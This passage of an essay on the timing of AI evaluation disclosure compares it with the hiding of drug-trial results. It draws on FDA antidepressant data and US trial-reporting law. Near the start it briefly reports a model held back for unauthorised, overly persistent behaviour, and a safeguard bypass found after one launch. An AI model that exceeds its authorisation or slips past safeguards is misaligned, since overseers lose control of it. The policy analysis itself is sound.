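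- Nobody uses the model before its public release. In fact, developers increasingly use their most capable models to automate AI research, with little outside oversight, as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, observe. Some of the harm could therefore come before the calculation starts counting.

### If nobody acts on the results

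The first of these assumptions matters most. The 5% in the example combines the chance that the model is dangerous, the chance that the tests reveal this and the chance that someone then acts on it. If the last of these is zero, so is *p*. The dangerous model still does as much harm, but earlier disclosure would prevent none of it, so the 14-day wait has only drawbacks.

*Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026), which deals with child sexual abuse material, argues that disclosing a model's safeguards helps only if the model can't be released without them. At present, developers can release models that have no safeguards against such material. Disclosure could even do harm, because a document that helps a responsible buyer find a well-protected model also helps an offender find an unprotected one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that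 it is time to go beyond transparency, with mandatory testing and the power to have releases "blocked or reversed" if a model fails.

Customers can respond to evaluation results by choosing another model, without waiting for a restriction. That protects them from a model that leaks their data or deletes their files. It does much less to stop people from using a model to help build weapons, because the customers who cause concern want that ability.

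Developers themselves seem to act on bad results most often. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its researchers raised concerns. OpenAI's head of safety systems said in Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorised behaviour. Two months later Anthropic postponed a model by six weeks and limited staff use of it. Amodei said the company's misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, weren't yet good enough for more capable models, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

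These cases show that a restriction is possible, but they also weaken the argument for publishing early, because both companies acted on what they knew internally, without needing a public report. If developers reliably did this, publication would matter only when outsiders judged the results differently.

Suppose, in the example, that the developer would itself hold back four out of five of the models that ought to be held back, and that outsiders would catch the fifth if they saw the results in time. If the developer tests on time but publishes late, *p* falls from 0.05 to 0.01, and the expected loss is 0.22 units for the closed model and 3.65 for open weights. If it tests late, it can't hold back any of the five, and the expected losses return to 1.1 and 18.25, five times those from late publication alone.

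The four-fifths figure is also invented, and it is probably too generous for some companies. The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic are well known because the companies announced them. When a company accepts a worrying result, outsiders learn of it only if the company publishes it or someone leaks it. A developer that is casual about publishing its results may also be casual about acting on them, although a missing card doesn't prove this.

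### Are later results better results?

Companies have a reasonable argument for publishing results later. Reuel and colleagues found that reports on social impacts tend to be more detailed when they are published after a release than when they come with it. Much of the difference comes from who writes them. On a scale from 0 to 3, developers' own reports averaged 0.77 for detail and outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64. The gap is somewhat inflated because only developers get a zero for publishing nothing. But most independent researchers can't test a model until it is released, so much of the best evidence has to come afterward.

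That is a good reason to want later reports from outsiders, but it doesn't justify a delay by the developer, which had access to the model all along. A company that publishes a short report at launch can still publish a longer one afterwards, as Google eventually did.

Tests before deployment can also miss problems that appear once a model is in use. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic had the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organizations spend thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, but soon after the launch someone reported the narrower bypass that led to the government's order. Anthropic had said at launch that it expected people to find weaknesses eventually. Bommasani and colleagues argue more generally that no safety policy can prevent every serious harm, and recommend a system for reporting harmful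 incidents once models are in use. Information of this kind can't exist before deployment, so it isn't lost when evaluations are disclosed late.

A more technical objection to early reporting is that the report may describe an unfinished version of the model. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting template, partly addresses this by asking developers to state whether the results come from a version other than the released one, and when each audience received them. Readers who know that a score belongs to an earlier version can allow for the difference, which they can't do if they have no score.

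Results published after deployment may not describe the current model either, because developers keep changing models after release. They retrain them, rewrite their standing instructions and adjust the filters around them, often under the same product name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for a succession of models over 19 months, with ten documented releases. Abraham and Bucknall also checked the safety documents of nine developers and found that only Anthropic had named the exact version it tested. A report published three months after launch may describe the model then in use more accurately than the original card does, but the next update can make it outdated too.

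## What happened in medicine when trial results could be withheld?

Researchers can count the unpublished results of many American drug trials because drug companies had to give the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines they may sell in the United States. Outsiders can't do the same for results that AI companies leave unpublished. When researchers compared the FDA's files on antidepressants with the medical journals, the drugs looked about a third more effective in the journals.

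### Why the FDA's files can serve as the complete record

Before starting a trial to support an application to sell a drug, a company must register the trial with the FDA. It submits a protocol that fixes the main measurement (the primary outcome) and the method of analysis. After the trial, it gives the FDA the raw data and the results, analyzed by that method. Turner (2004), drawing on experience as an FDA reviewer, reports in *A Taxpayer-Funded Clinical Trials Registry and Results Database* that a physician, a statistician, a pharmacologist and others then write long reviews of the application, often rerunning the company's analyses.

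The FDA learns of a trial before anyone knows its results, so the company can't hide it from the agency afterwards. Nor can it present a favorable secondary measurement to the FDA as the one it had planned to rely on.

The FDA's files omit trials that companies run after approval, and many that universities and foundations pay for. Ioannidis (2008), in *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, adds that registration can't fix a biased design, and that the FDA's own figures probably make the drugs look somewhat better than they are. Comparing the files with the journals therefore shows how much of the FDA's information never reached readers, but it may understate how far the journals were from the truth.

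### Seventy-four trials of twelve antidepressants

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) draws on the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004, including Prozac, Zoloft and Paxil. The reviews covered 74 short-term, placebo-controlled trials with 12,564 patients. The researchers noted the FDA's verdict on each trial and then looked for a matching journal article. If they found none in databases or reference lists, they sent the manufacturer a certified letter before concluding that the trial had never been published.

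| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | No publication found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

A "questionable" trial was usually one in which the drug failed on the primary outcome but did well on several secondary ones. Journal articles presented only 3 of the 36 questionable or negative trials as questionable or negative. A doctor who read every article would have found 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) reported as favourable, whereas the FDA judged 38 of 74 (51%) favourable.

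The 11 articles that contradicted the FDA each presented a favourable result as if it were the main one. Nine omitted the disappointing primary outcome, and the other two gave it less prominence than the favourable results.

Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. The missing trials weren't noticeably smaller than the published ones. Some may have had flaws, but the companies were well funded and had followed international guidelines, so the researchers thought the companies owed the patients who took part a public explanation of why the results weren't published. The count of 23 is somewhat too high, because the researchers excluded articles covering several trials and so probably counted some trials as unpublished that had appeared in those articles.

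### How much better the drugs looked

Trials use different rating scales for depression, so researchers convert their results into effect sizes before combining them. They take the average improvement on the drug, subtract the average improvement on the placebo, and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely patients differ from one another:

effect size = (improvement on drug − improvement on placebo) ÷ standard deviation

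An effect size of zero means the drug did no better than the placebo. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

Across the 12 drugs, the average effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, which is 32% higher. The inflation ranged from 11% to 69% for individual drugs. All 12 still beat the placebo on the FDA's figures, but their effects were modest and the journals made them look larger.

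The published figures also show where the inflation came from. According to the FDA's data, the average effect was 0.37 in published trials and 0.15 in unpublished ones. Leaving out the unpublished trials raised the average from 0.31 to 0.37, and the way authors presented the published ones raised it to 0.41. Very roughly, publication bias accounts for three-fifths of the inflation and outcome reporting bias for the rest.

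Ioannidis cites a British consensus that a difference matters to patients if it reaches 0.5, or 3 points on the Hamilton scale, a standard depression rating. On that conversion, the extra 0.10 in the journals is about 0.6 of a point, for a total of about 2.5. But for four of the 12 drugs, the journal figure was above 0.5, while none reached it in the FDA's data. Some researchers dispute that cut-off, but a doctor who applied it to the journal figures would have wrongly concluded that those four drugs made a difference that matters to patients.

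Selective reporting also distorted comparisons between drugs, because companies had left out different shares of their trials. *Impact of Reporting Bias in Network Meta-Analysis of Antidepressant Placebo-Controlled Trials* (Trinquart, Abbé and Ravaud, 2012) used the same data to estimate which of the 12 antidepressants was most effective. Mirtazapine had a 30% chance of being the best based on the journal data, but a 7% chance based on the FDA's data. The paper also included funnel plots, graphs in which missing trials are supposed to show up as a lopsided pattern. The published trials looked symmetrical for every drug, so the plots would not have warned a reader who had only the journals.

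This study covers only antidepressants, which may be an unusually bad case. *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* applied the same method to schizophrenia drugs and found that 4 of 24 trials (17%) were unpublished, compared with 31% for antidepressants.

### The four newer drugs

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis with 30 trials, involving 13,747 patients, of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The paper classed a trial's publication as transparent if it agreed with the FDA's verdict.

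All 15 positive trials were reported transparently, as were 7 of the 15 others. Among trials that weren't positive, the transparent share rose from 11% for the older drugs to 47%. (The 11% is 4 trials out of 37. The 2008 paper had 3 out of 36, so one trial seems to have changed category.) The average effect size was 0.24 in the FDA's data and 0.29 in the journals. The journals therefore inflated the effect by 0.05, about a fifth of the FDA figure, compared with 0.10, about a third, for the older drugs.

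The results for individual drugs are less even than these averages suggest.

| Drug | Approved | Positive trials | Other trials | Other trials published transparently | Effect size, FDA | Effect size, journals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desvenlafaxine | February 2008 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Vilazodone | January 2011 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Levomilnacipran | July 2013 | 4 | 1 | 1 | Virtually the same as in journals | Virtually the same as at the FDA |
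| Vortioxetine | September 2013 | 5 | 4 | 4 | Virtually the same as in journals | Virtually the same as at the FDA |

For the first two drugs, companies reported 2 of 10 unsuccessful trials transparently, not much better than before. For the two that the FDA approved in 2013, they reported all five unsuccessful trials that way. This is encouraging, but five trials of two drugs are weak evidence that the problem had gone away, especially since a company probably decides how to publish all of a drug's trials together. The change came after journals adopted rules on registering trials in 2005 and Congress did in 2007, although Turner and colleagues think that lawsuits and bad publicity might have caused much of it anyway.

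The fall in inflation is less certain than the rise in transparent reporting. The researchers couldn't test it statistically, and it depends on which doses they counted. When they counted only doses the FDA had unambiguously approved, both averages were 0.33 and the inflation disappeared. But the FDA picks the doses that performed best, so this comparison leaves out many results that companies had most reason to withhold.

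### Vilazodone: trials that never appeared

Vilazodone is a clear example of publication bias. Unger (2010), in *Deputy Office Director Decisional Memo*, gives the FDA's reasons for approving it. (The memo's date of January 2010 must be a slip for 2011, since the company didn't apply until March 2010.)

The drug's developers began with five eight-week trials involving about 2,000 patients. Vilazodone didn't significantly outperform the placebo on the primary outcome in any of them, and Unger wrote that "none were even close". Three of the trials also included an established antidepressant, which didn't beat the placebo either, so those trials may have been unable to detect any drug's effect. The other two didn't include an established antidepressant, and Unger thought they could be called negative.

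Two further trials, with 877 patients, used a dose of 40 mg and a different depression scale for the primary outcome. Patients started at about 31 or 32 points, and vilazodone beat the placebo by 3.2 points in one trial and 2.5 in the other. Unger considered the effect "at best, only modest" but statistically convincing, and agreed that the FDA should approve the drug.

Both successful trials appeared in journals, and none of the five unsuccessful ones did. FDA staff knew that the drug had succeeded in two of seven trials, but a doctor who relied on journals would have seen only the two successes.

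The explanation may be innocent, since the rights to vilazodone changed hands many times and a new owner may have had little interest in writing up an earlier owner's failed trials. Those trials also mostly tested doses other than 40 mg, which makes them weaker evidence against the approved dose. A doctor might reasonably discount them for that reason, but would have to know about them first.

### Desvenlafaxine: two failures published as a success

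Trials 309 and 317 of desvenlafaxine show how outcome reporting bias works. The FDA judged both negative. The company never published them separately, and they appeared together in Lieberman, Montgomery and colleagues (2008), *A pooled analysis of two placebo-controlled trials of desvenlafaxine*. Its abstract describes the individual studies as "underpowered" because patients on the placebo had improved so much. It then reports that desvenlafaxine was significantly better than the placebo in the combined data, by 2.34 points on the Hamilton scale.

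Combining two small trials can reveal a real effect that neither could establish alone. Turner and colleagues checked whether that had happened here by combining the results the FDA held for the two trials. They got an effect size of 0.10, and zero was well within the margin of error.

The published result also depended on a change in how the analysts handled patients who dropped out. The primary analysis had carried each patient's last recorded score forward to the end of the trial. The article instead used a statistical model of scores over time. That model is a respectable method, and carrying scores forward has known weaknesses, but analysts who can choose a method after seeing the data can usually find one that gives a more favorable result. This is why a protocol fixes the method in advance. The article left the disappointing results of the separate trials out of the abstract and first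 reported them on the fifth page of the results section.

Companies have argued that a trial counts as published if it appears in a pooled article, which combines results from several trials. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* (de Vries, Roest and colleagues, 2018) examined 107 pooled articles on antidepressants. Of 51 trials that weren't positive, 21 had appeared only in such articles, compared with 2 of 54 positive trials. Only four of the 107 articles reported separately, for each trial, whether the drug beat a placebo. One duloxetine trial appeared in 44 articles and another in 36, so a trial could be in print dozens of times while its main result remained hard to find.

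Authors can also report a disappointing result accurately and still write an upbeat conclusion. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* (de Vries, Roest and colleagues, 2018) examined 77 published antidepressant trials, old and new, for this practice. It found only four whose authors stated unambiguously that the drug had been no more effective than the placebo, although 25 should have done so according to the FDA's verdicts.

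### The regulator knew and the doctors didn't

The FDA had the results of all these trials before it approved the drugs. In that sense, the companies had disclosed them before deployment, to an expert body that could refuse approval. But that disclosure didn't correct the journals doctors read. Half of the 12 older drugs had been on the market since August 1996 or earlier, and the comparison with the FDA's files came out only in January 2008.

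Turner wrote in 2004 that the FDA's review took place "entirely outside of the public domain". The agency had begun posting some reviews on its website, but only for approved uses, and even some of those were missing without explanation. For eight of the 12 older antidepressants, the 2008 study relied on paper copies that colleagues had obtained through freedom-of-information requests. Such requests didn't always produce the whole record. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* requested the files on six antidepressants, but the files it received lacked the average improvement for nine trials, none of which had shown a significant benefit.

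Experts who reviewed the literature for a living could be misled too. Turner describes a review article reporting that a form of paroxetine, the drug in Paxil, had worked against panic disorder in three well-designed studies. The FDA's statistician had found that one of the three was strongly positive, one missed its primary outcome but offered some support, and one was clearly negative.

Unsuccessful trials could be easy to miss even when the FDA's staff wrote for doctors. The head of the agency's psychiatry division summarised its review of vilazodone in a journal (Laughren, 2011). The abstract says that the FDA had the raw data from the drug's trials and concludes that vilazodone is effective at 40 mg, but it doesn't mention the five unsuccessful trials.

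The FDA could approve these drugs properly and still leave doctors badly informed, because it only had to decide whether a drug worked at all and was safe enough to sell. Gøtzsche (2011) points out in *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* that two successful placebo-controlled trials can be enough for approval, even if the drug failed in many others. Doctors also need to know how well a drug works and whether another would be better, and the missing trials would have changed the answers to both questions.

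Gøtzsche gives the example of the British body that writes treatment guidelines, which was preparing advice on depression in children. It would have recommended antidepressants based on the published trials alone. It had no legal right to see the unpublished trials, but the British drug regulator released them, and the evidence from all the trials together no longer supported a recommendation.

### Rosiglitazone: a withheld harm

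Both of Turner's studies measured benefits, but companies can also withhold evidence of harm. Gøtzsche describes a well-documented case involving rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug from the company now called GSK. He writes as an advocate for a law on open trial data, but the sequence of events doesn't depend on his argument.

In 1999, the company finished a trial in which rosiglitazone caused more heart problems than a competing drug. According to an email that The New York Times later obtained, an executive wrote that the data "should not see the light of day to anyone outside of GSK". In 2004, the World Health Organization alerted the company to heart problems among patients taking rosiglitazone. The company combined its trial results, confirmed the warning, and in 2006 sent the analysis to the FDA and its European counterpart. Neither agency published it, because they treated trial results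 as the company's property.

The public found out because of a lawsuit about another drug, paroxetine. In 2004, New York's attorney general accused the company of concealing paroxetine's harms, and the settlement required the company to post its trial results online. Independent researchers used those results to assemble 42 trials of rosiglitazone, 27 of them unpublished, and reported in 2007 that rosiglitazone raised the risk of heart attacks.

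Experts continued to disagree about the size of that risk. In a large trial the company ran after the drug went on sale, complications were about equally common with rosiglitazone and with the comparison treatment. An FDA scientist then reviewed 549 of the patients' case reports and found that heart problems were missing from the results. These omissions favoured rosiglitazone four times as often as they didn't. European regulators eventually suspended the drug, while the FDA let it stay on the market.

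The two agencies had held the company's analysis since 2006. Until the independent study came out the following year, doctors were prescribing rosiglitazone without being able to see that analysis. Their patients were people with diabetes, who already have a high risk of heart disease.

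## What did trial registration and reporting laws change?

Drug companies could hide unsuccessful trials because few people outside the FDA knew that those trials existed. Registration and reporting rules try to prevent this. Registration puts each trial on a public list at the start, so outsiders can notice if its results never appear. Reporting rules require the trial's sponsor (the company or institution in charge of it) to post the results there, whether or not a journal publishes them. The main list for American trials is ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US government opened in 2000.

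### Three rules in twelve years

At first, sponsors had to register only a small number of trials. In 2005, medical journals set a broader rule through the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. They would consider a trial for publication only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling anyone (Mayo-Wilson, Heyward and colleagues, 2018, *Clinical trial registration and reporting*). Registrations rose, but journals followed the rule voluntarily and could still publish unregistered trials (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018, *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval*). The rule also gave journals little influence over companies that did not want to publish.

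Congress made registration a legal duty in 2007, in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act (FDAAA). The law covers most trials of drugs, biological products and medical devices that the FDA regulates, but not the earliest drug trials (phase 1) or small feasibility studies of devices. It also required summary results to be posted, generally within a year of the "primary completion date", when researchers collect the last data for the main measurement. The 2007 law required results only for products the FDA had approved for at least one use, so a company that abandoned a drug after a disappointing trial could still withhold the results.

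The government took almost another decade to write the detailed regulations, known as the Final Rule, which came into force on 18 January 2017. Zarin, Tse and colleagues (2016), in *Trial Reporting in ClinicalTrials.gov*, who worked on the rule as government officials, blamed low compliance partly on ambiguities in the law. The Final Rule made several changes:

- Sponsors have to report results for unapproved products too.
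- They fill in a set of fields on the website from which anyone can usually work out whether the law covers a trial.
- They submit the full protocol and the plan for the statistical analysis together with the results.
- The website posts what it receives within 30 days, with a disclaimer if problems remain. Previously, staff held back any record that failed their quality checks. Zarin and colleagues give the example of a trial whose participants had an average age of 624.

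### Before the trial and after it

Sponsors must register a trial no later than 21 days after the first participant enrols. This is slightly later than the journals' deadline, but still before anyone knows the outcome. Sponsors must say what they will measure, in what form and when, such as the change in blood pressure after three months. If a journal article then gives the change after six months, readers can see that the timing has changed. The website also keeps a history of edits to each record, so a sponsor can't secretly change its plan.

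This protection has gaps. The method of analysis is in the protocol, which sponsors don't have to make public until they post the results. A reader can therefore check only afterwards whether the analysts changed their method, as they did with desvenlafaxine. Registrations for trials of devices that the FDA hasn't approved or cleared also stay private until it does, unless the sponsor agrees to earlier publication.

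The duty to report results comes later. A sponsor still seeking approval for a product can certify this and delay its results by up to two more years, for a total of three. Zou and colleagues write that sponsors must post results within 30 days of the drug's approval. Doctors may therefore be able to prescribe a new drug for several weeks before its summary results appear on the public website, although the FDA sees the full data before the drug goes on sale.

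### Trials behind approved drugs

Zou and colleagues studied 37 drugs for neurological and psychiatric conditions that the FDA approved between 2005 and 2014. They compared the FDA's verdicts with journal articles, as Turner and colleagues had done for antidepressants, and also searched ClinicalTrials.gov. The 2007 law covered 41 of the 142 trials because they started after Congress passed it or were still running at the end of 2007.

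| | 101 trials before the law | 41 trials under the law |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 65 (64%) | 41 (100%) |
| Results on ClinicalTrials.gov | 10 (10%) | 41 (100%) |
| Positive trials, published in line with the FDA's verdict | 72 of 72 | 35 of 35 |
| Other trials, published in line with the FDA's verdict | 12 of 29 | 5 of 6 |
| Other trials, published misleadingly | 7 of 29 | 1 of 6 |
| Other trials, unpublished | 10 of 29 | 0 of 6 |

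Before the law, positive trials were about one and a half times as likely to be published in a journal as other trials. Under the law, journals published every trial of both kinds. Zou and colleagues' table shows that articles on the later trials were free of misleading interpretations with one exception, so their claim that this was uniformly true is slightly too strong.

The rise in registration is convincing. The rise in results reporting is also real, but the starting figure of 10% exaggerates it. ClinicalTrials.gov had no section for results until 2008, and many sponsors of the older trials had finished before they could post any. Under the law, sponsors posted the results of 32 of the 41 trials within 30 days of the drug's approval, and the public had to wait longer for the other nine.

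The finding about publication bias is much weaker, because it depends on six trials. Before the law, journals published 19 of the 29 trials that weren't positive. If that rate hadn't changed, there would still have been about an 8% chance of all six later trials being published. Zou and colleagues put the probability of such a large change arising by chance at 0.002. But their formula treats the later publication rate as exact because journals published every later trial in both groups, and six trials are too few to justify that confidence. They also tested only the trials that the FDA judged clearly negative, of which journals published 5 of 13 before the law and 5 of 5 under it, and found weaker evidence, with a probability of 0.04.

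The sample also contains no trials of drugs that companies abandoned or the FDA rejected, because all 37 drugs won approval. Zou and colleagues excluded "failed" trials too, which usually means trials in which even an established drug didn't beat the placebo. Three of the five vilazodone trials that never appeared in a journal fit that description. Leaving such trials out probably makes publication look more complete than it was, although it's hard to tell whether this favours the earlier period or the later one.

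A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the law's effect from that of other changes around the same time. The journals' rule came only two years earlier, and companies were under pressure from campaigners and lawsuits to disclose more. Zou and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude only that the law "likely contributed". They cite a similar study, which found that registration and publication also rose for heart and diabetes drugs. The improvement that Turner and colleagues saw in newer antidepressants adds less support than it seems to, because three of their four drugs are also in Zou and colleagues' sample.

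### All the trials that owed results

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, asked a simpler question about many more trials. They downloaded the whole registry, which held 316,342 trials on 16 September 2019, and wrote software to find those that the Final Rule covered and whose results were due. After they excluded trials with permission to report late and any whose status was uncertain, 4,209 remained.

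Sponsors had reported 1,722 of these on time (40.9%) and 2,686 at all (63.8%), leaving 1,523 with no results on the website. Half of all trials took more than 424 days to report, 59 days past the deadline. The on-time rate had been flat since July 2018, so there was little sign that sponsors were still adjusting to a new rule. The Final Rule had removed most of the ambiguity in the requirements, so ambiguity cannot explain much of the shortfall.

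After adjusting for differences between trials, DeVito and colleagues found that companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other non-government institutions. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) The gap between experienced and inexperienced sponsors was larger. The quarter of sponsors with the most registered trials had nearly 12 times the odds of the quarter with the fewest. The US government, which wrote the rule, reported results on time for only 31.4% of its own trials.

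These figures are still better than earlier ones. *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson, Chiswell and colleagues, 2015) found that sponsors had reported results within a year for 13.4% of 13,327 trials that ended between 2008 and 2012. The rise from 13.4% to 40.9% probably overstates the improvement, because before the Final Rule nobody could tell exactly which trials the law covered, and the older sample includes some that it didn't cover.

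The share of trials with results has grown since 2019. The FDAAA TrialsTracker, a public website run by DeVito and colleagues, updates its count every day. In April 2025 it listed results for 20,039 of 25,691 trials (78%), according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (Malički, Nachev and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes these as results reported within a year, but the figure more likely includes late results, because otherwise on-time reporting would have almost doubled since 2019.

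The FDA (2026) gave a less favourable estimate, announcing that 29.6% of the trials "highly likely" to fall under the law had no results on the website. Its announcement doesn't give the period covered, and the agency may not have selected trials in the same way as the TrialsTracker. Together, the two counts suggest that between a fifth and a third of the results sponsors owe are missing, nearly two decades after Congress passed the law.

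### Results that don't match

A sponsor can meet its reporting deadline and still leave readers unsure what happened in the trial. In *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020) compared journal articles on 94 large, late-stage trials with the results posted on ClinicalTrials.gov. The articles had appeared in leading medical journals in 2016 and the first half of 2017. The researchers found at least one discrepancy for 74% of the trials.

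That figure also includes items that Talebi and colleagues couldn't compare. If the article listed serious side effects by type and the website gave only a total, they counted the trial as having a discrepancy, even if both were correct.

| Item | Differed | Could not be compared |
|---|---|---|
| Main measurement of benefit | 20 trials (21%) | 4 trials (4%) |
| Serious side effects | 24 trials (26%) | 28 trials (30%) |
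| Treatment details, such as dose | 11 trials (12%) | None |

The 20 trials with discrepancies in the main measurement are the most worrying. The sponsor gave a different measurement in each place in only one of them. In the other 19, the numbers differed for the same measurement. Talebi and colleagues say that discrepancies were often small, and they suggest innocent explanations, such as data that arrived after the article came out. They didn't check whether the journal versions tended to make the treatment look better, so their findings aren't evidence of outcome reporting bias in the way that Turner's are. But a reader who finds two different results for the same trial can't easily tell which is right.

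This was also a favourable sample. Companies had paid for 95% of the trials, and every trial had both an article in a leading journal and results on the website. Talebi and colleagues think the problem is probably worse in other trials.

### How all three can be right

These studies cover different trials and count different things, so they don't contradict one another. But researchers who cite only one of them can make the law look like a success or a failure.

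| Study | Trials | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 41 trials behind approved drugs | Results on the website by March 2017 | 100% |
| DeVito and colleagues | 4,209 trials with results due | Results within a year | 40.9% |
| DeVito and colleagues | The same 4,209 trials | Results at any time | 63.8% |
| Talebi and colleagues | 94 trials in leading journals | At least one item that differed or couldn't be compared | 74% |

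The type of sponsor probably explains most of the gap between the first two. Zou's trials all had industry funding and supported successful applications to the FDA. Such companies have staff who deal with regulators, and the FDA has already seen their results, so they gain little by keeping them off the website and could get into trouble for it. DeVito's trials include some run by university doctors with a single small study and some run by companies whose drug failed. The FDA's inspection record fits this explanation. Its inspectors found few violations in more than 430 inspections between 2017 and October 2023, according to a letter from the FDA (2024), but the agency is presumably less likely to inspect sponsors that have little business before it.

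The law's limited scope also affects what readers can find. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (Califf, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the law appears to cover less than 15% of the registered studies that started between January 2017 and January 2023. Malički and colleagues examined 1,091 trials with links to seven California universities that finished collecting their main data between 2014 and 2017. The law required reporting for only 92 of them, and just two of those were both overdue and a California university's responsibility. Almost a fifth of the 1,091 trials had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov or in a journal or conference paper after five years.

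None of these researchers measured whether the missing results were worse than the reported ones. Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner, said in the 2026 announcement that companies were suppressing unfavourable results "far too often". Wicks and Clissold, who are lawyers in this field, think this happens in a limited number of cases (*Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, 2026). In their experience, sponsors usually miss deadlines because staff leave, nobody knows who is responsible for reporting, or the company has closed. Government agencies also have a poor reporting record, which supports the lawyers' view because agencies have no share price to protect.

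DeVito and colleagues found that companies were more likely than other sponsors to report as the deadline approached, but their overdue trials were more likely to stay unreported. Some of those companies may have had something to hide, and others may have closed. Patients and doctors lose the results in both cases, but a fine would not get those results from a company that no longer exists.

### Eight notices and no fines

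The FDA has strong powers on paper. It can fine a sponsor up to $10,000 a day, a limit that had risen with inflation to $12,103 by the time of DeVito's study. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019. The National Institutes of Health, which funds much American medical research, can also refuse grants to researchers who don't report.

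Before imposing a fine, the FDA normally sends two warnings, starting with a "pre-notice" that asks the sponsor to fix the problem within 30 days. If the sponsor doesn't, the agency can issue a formal Notice of Noncompliance, which gives the sponsor another 30 days. Wicks and Clissold counted 232 pre-notices from 2013 to April 2026 and eight formal notices, all since 2021. In July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page of notices and penalties also listed eight formal notices and no fine against any of the recipients, so the FDA appears never to have imposed a fine under this law.

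These warnings can take years. Acceleron Pharma finished collecting the main data for a cancer drug trial in June 2017 and missed its deadline the following year. The FDA sent a pre-notice in July 2020 and a formal notice in April 2021, the first it had issued under the law, according to CenterWatch's *FDA Should Get Far More Aggressive About Clinical Trial Reporting, Study Says* (2021). The agency's response letter is dated December 2021, about three and a half years after the deadline. More recently, the FDA sent Mezzion Pharma a pre-notice in December 2023 but no formal notice until January 2026.

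The FDA explained its reluctance in the 2024 letter, which answered a petition from the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines. The agency refused the group's requests to send at least 250 pre-notices a year and to fine sponsors who ignored formal notices. It said staff must check confidential documents by hand to confirm that the law covers a trial, and that a fine requires evidence, witnesses and a hearing before an administrative judge, with several possible appeals. It preferred to spend its limited resources where they would most benefit public health. It did agree to publish its pre-notices, which it had begun doing in December 2023.

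Fines may since have become harder to impose. Morgan Lewis' *ClinicalTrials.gov Recent Action May Signal Increased Attention from FDA* (2025) notes that the Supreme Court's ruling in SEC v. Jarkesy has implications for other federal agencies. The ruling limited a financial regulator's use of in-house judges to impose penalties, and the FDA's process also starts with such a judge. Even without a fine, a formal notice can hurt a listed company, which may have to tell its shareholders about it.

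In a broader effort on 30 March 2026, the FDA sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, asking for voluntary compliance before issuing any pre-notice. Some messages apparently went to sponsors that had done nothing wrong. Citeline, which sells trial disclosure services, says the list seems to have included trials with valid permission to report late and others whose results were still going through quality checks.

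### Do reminders and public trackers work?

The FDA believes its warnings work very well. In December 2023, Robert Califf, then its commissioner, wrote in *The Importance of Clinical Trial Transparency and FDA Oversight* that more than 90% of the sponsors who got pre-notices had dealt with the problem, as had all five who had got formal notices by then. These figures are encouraging, but the agency chose which sponsors to warn and has no comparison group, so some might have reported anyway. The FDA also admits that it closed some cases without getting results, for example because the company no longer existed.

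*Improving research transparency with individualized report cards* (2025) describes better evidence from a randomised trial in 2014. Maruani and colleagues emailed reminders to the investigators of some completed trials of drugs already on the market, but not to others. Six months later, 24% of the trials in the reminder group had results on the website, compared with 14% of the rest. The reminders increased reporting, but about three-quarters of the trials that got one still had no results.

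If the FDA's 2026 messages had the same effect, about 300 more of the 3,000 trials would report results. The number could be higher, since a message from a regulator that can issue fines is more alarming than one from a researcher. Pre-notices seem more effective than simple reminders, but the FDA sends few of them. A freedom-of-information request turned up 58 from 2013 to April 2021, according to RAPS's *FDA could do more to enforce ClinicalTrials.gov*. The total has since risen to 232, an increase of about 35 a year. At that rate, the agency would need more than 80 years to send one for each of the 3,000 trials.

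Public trackers cost much less than enforcement and can cover every trial. The TrialsTracker lists each sponsor, each overdue trial, and the fines the FDA could in theory have collected. Its effect is hard to isolate, but the tracker was already running in 2018 and on-time reporting stayed flat until at least September 2019, so publicity alone did little at first.

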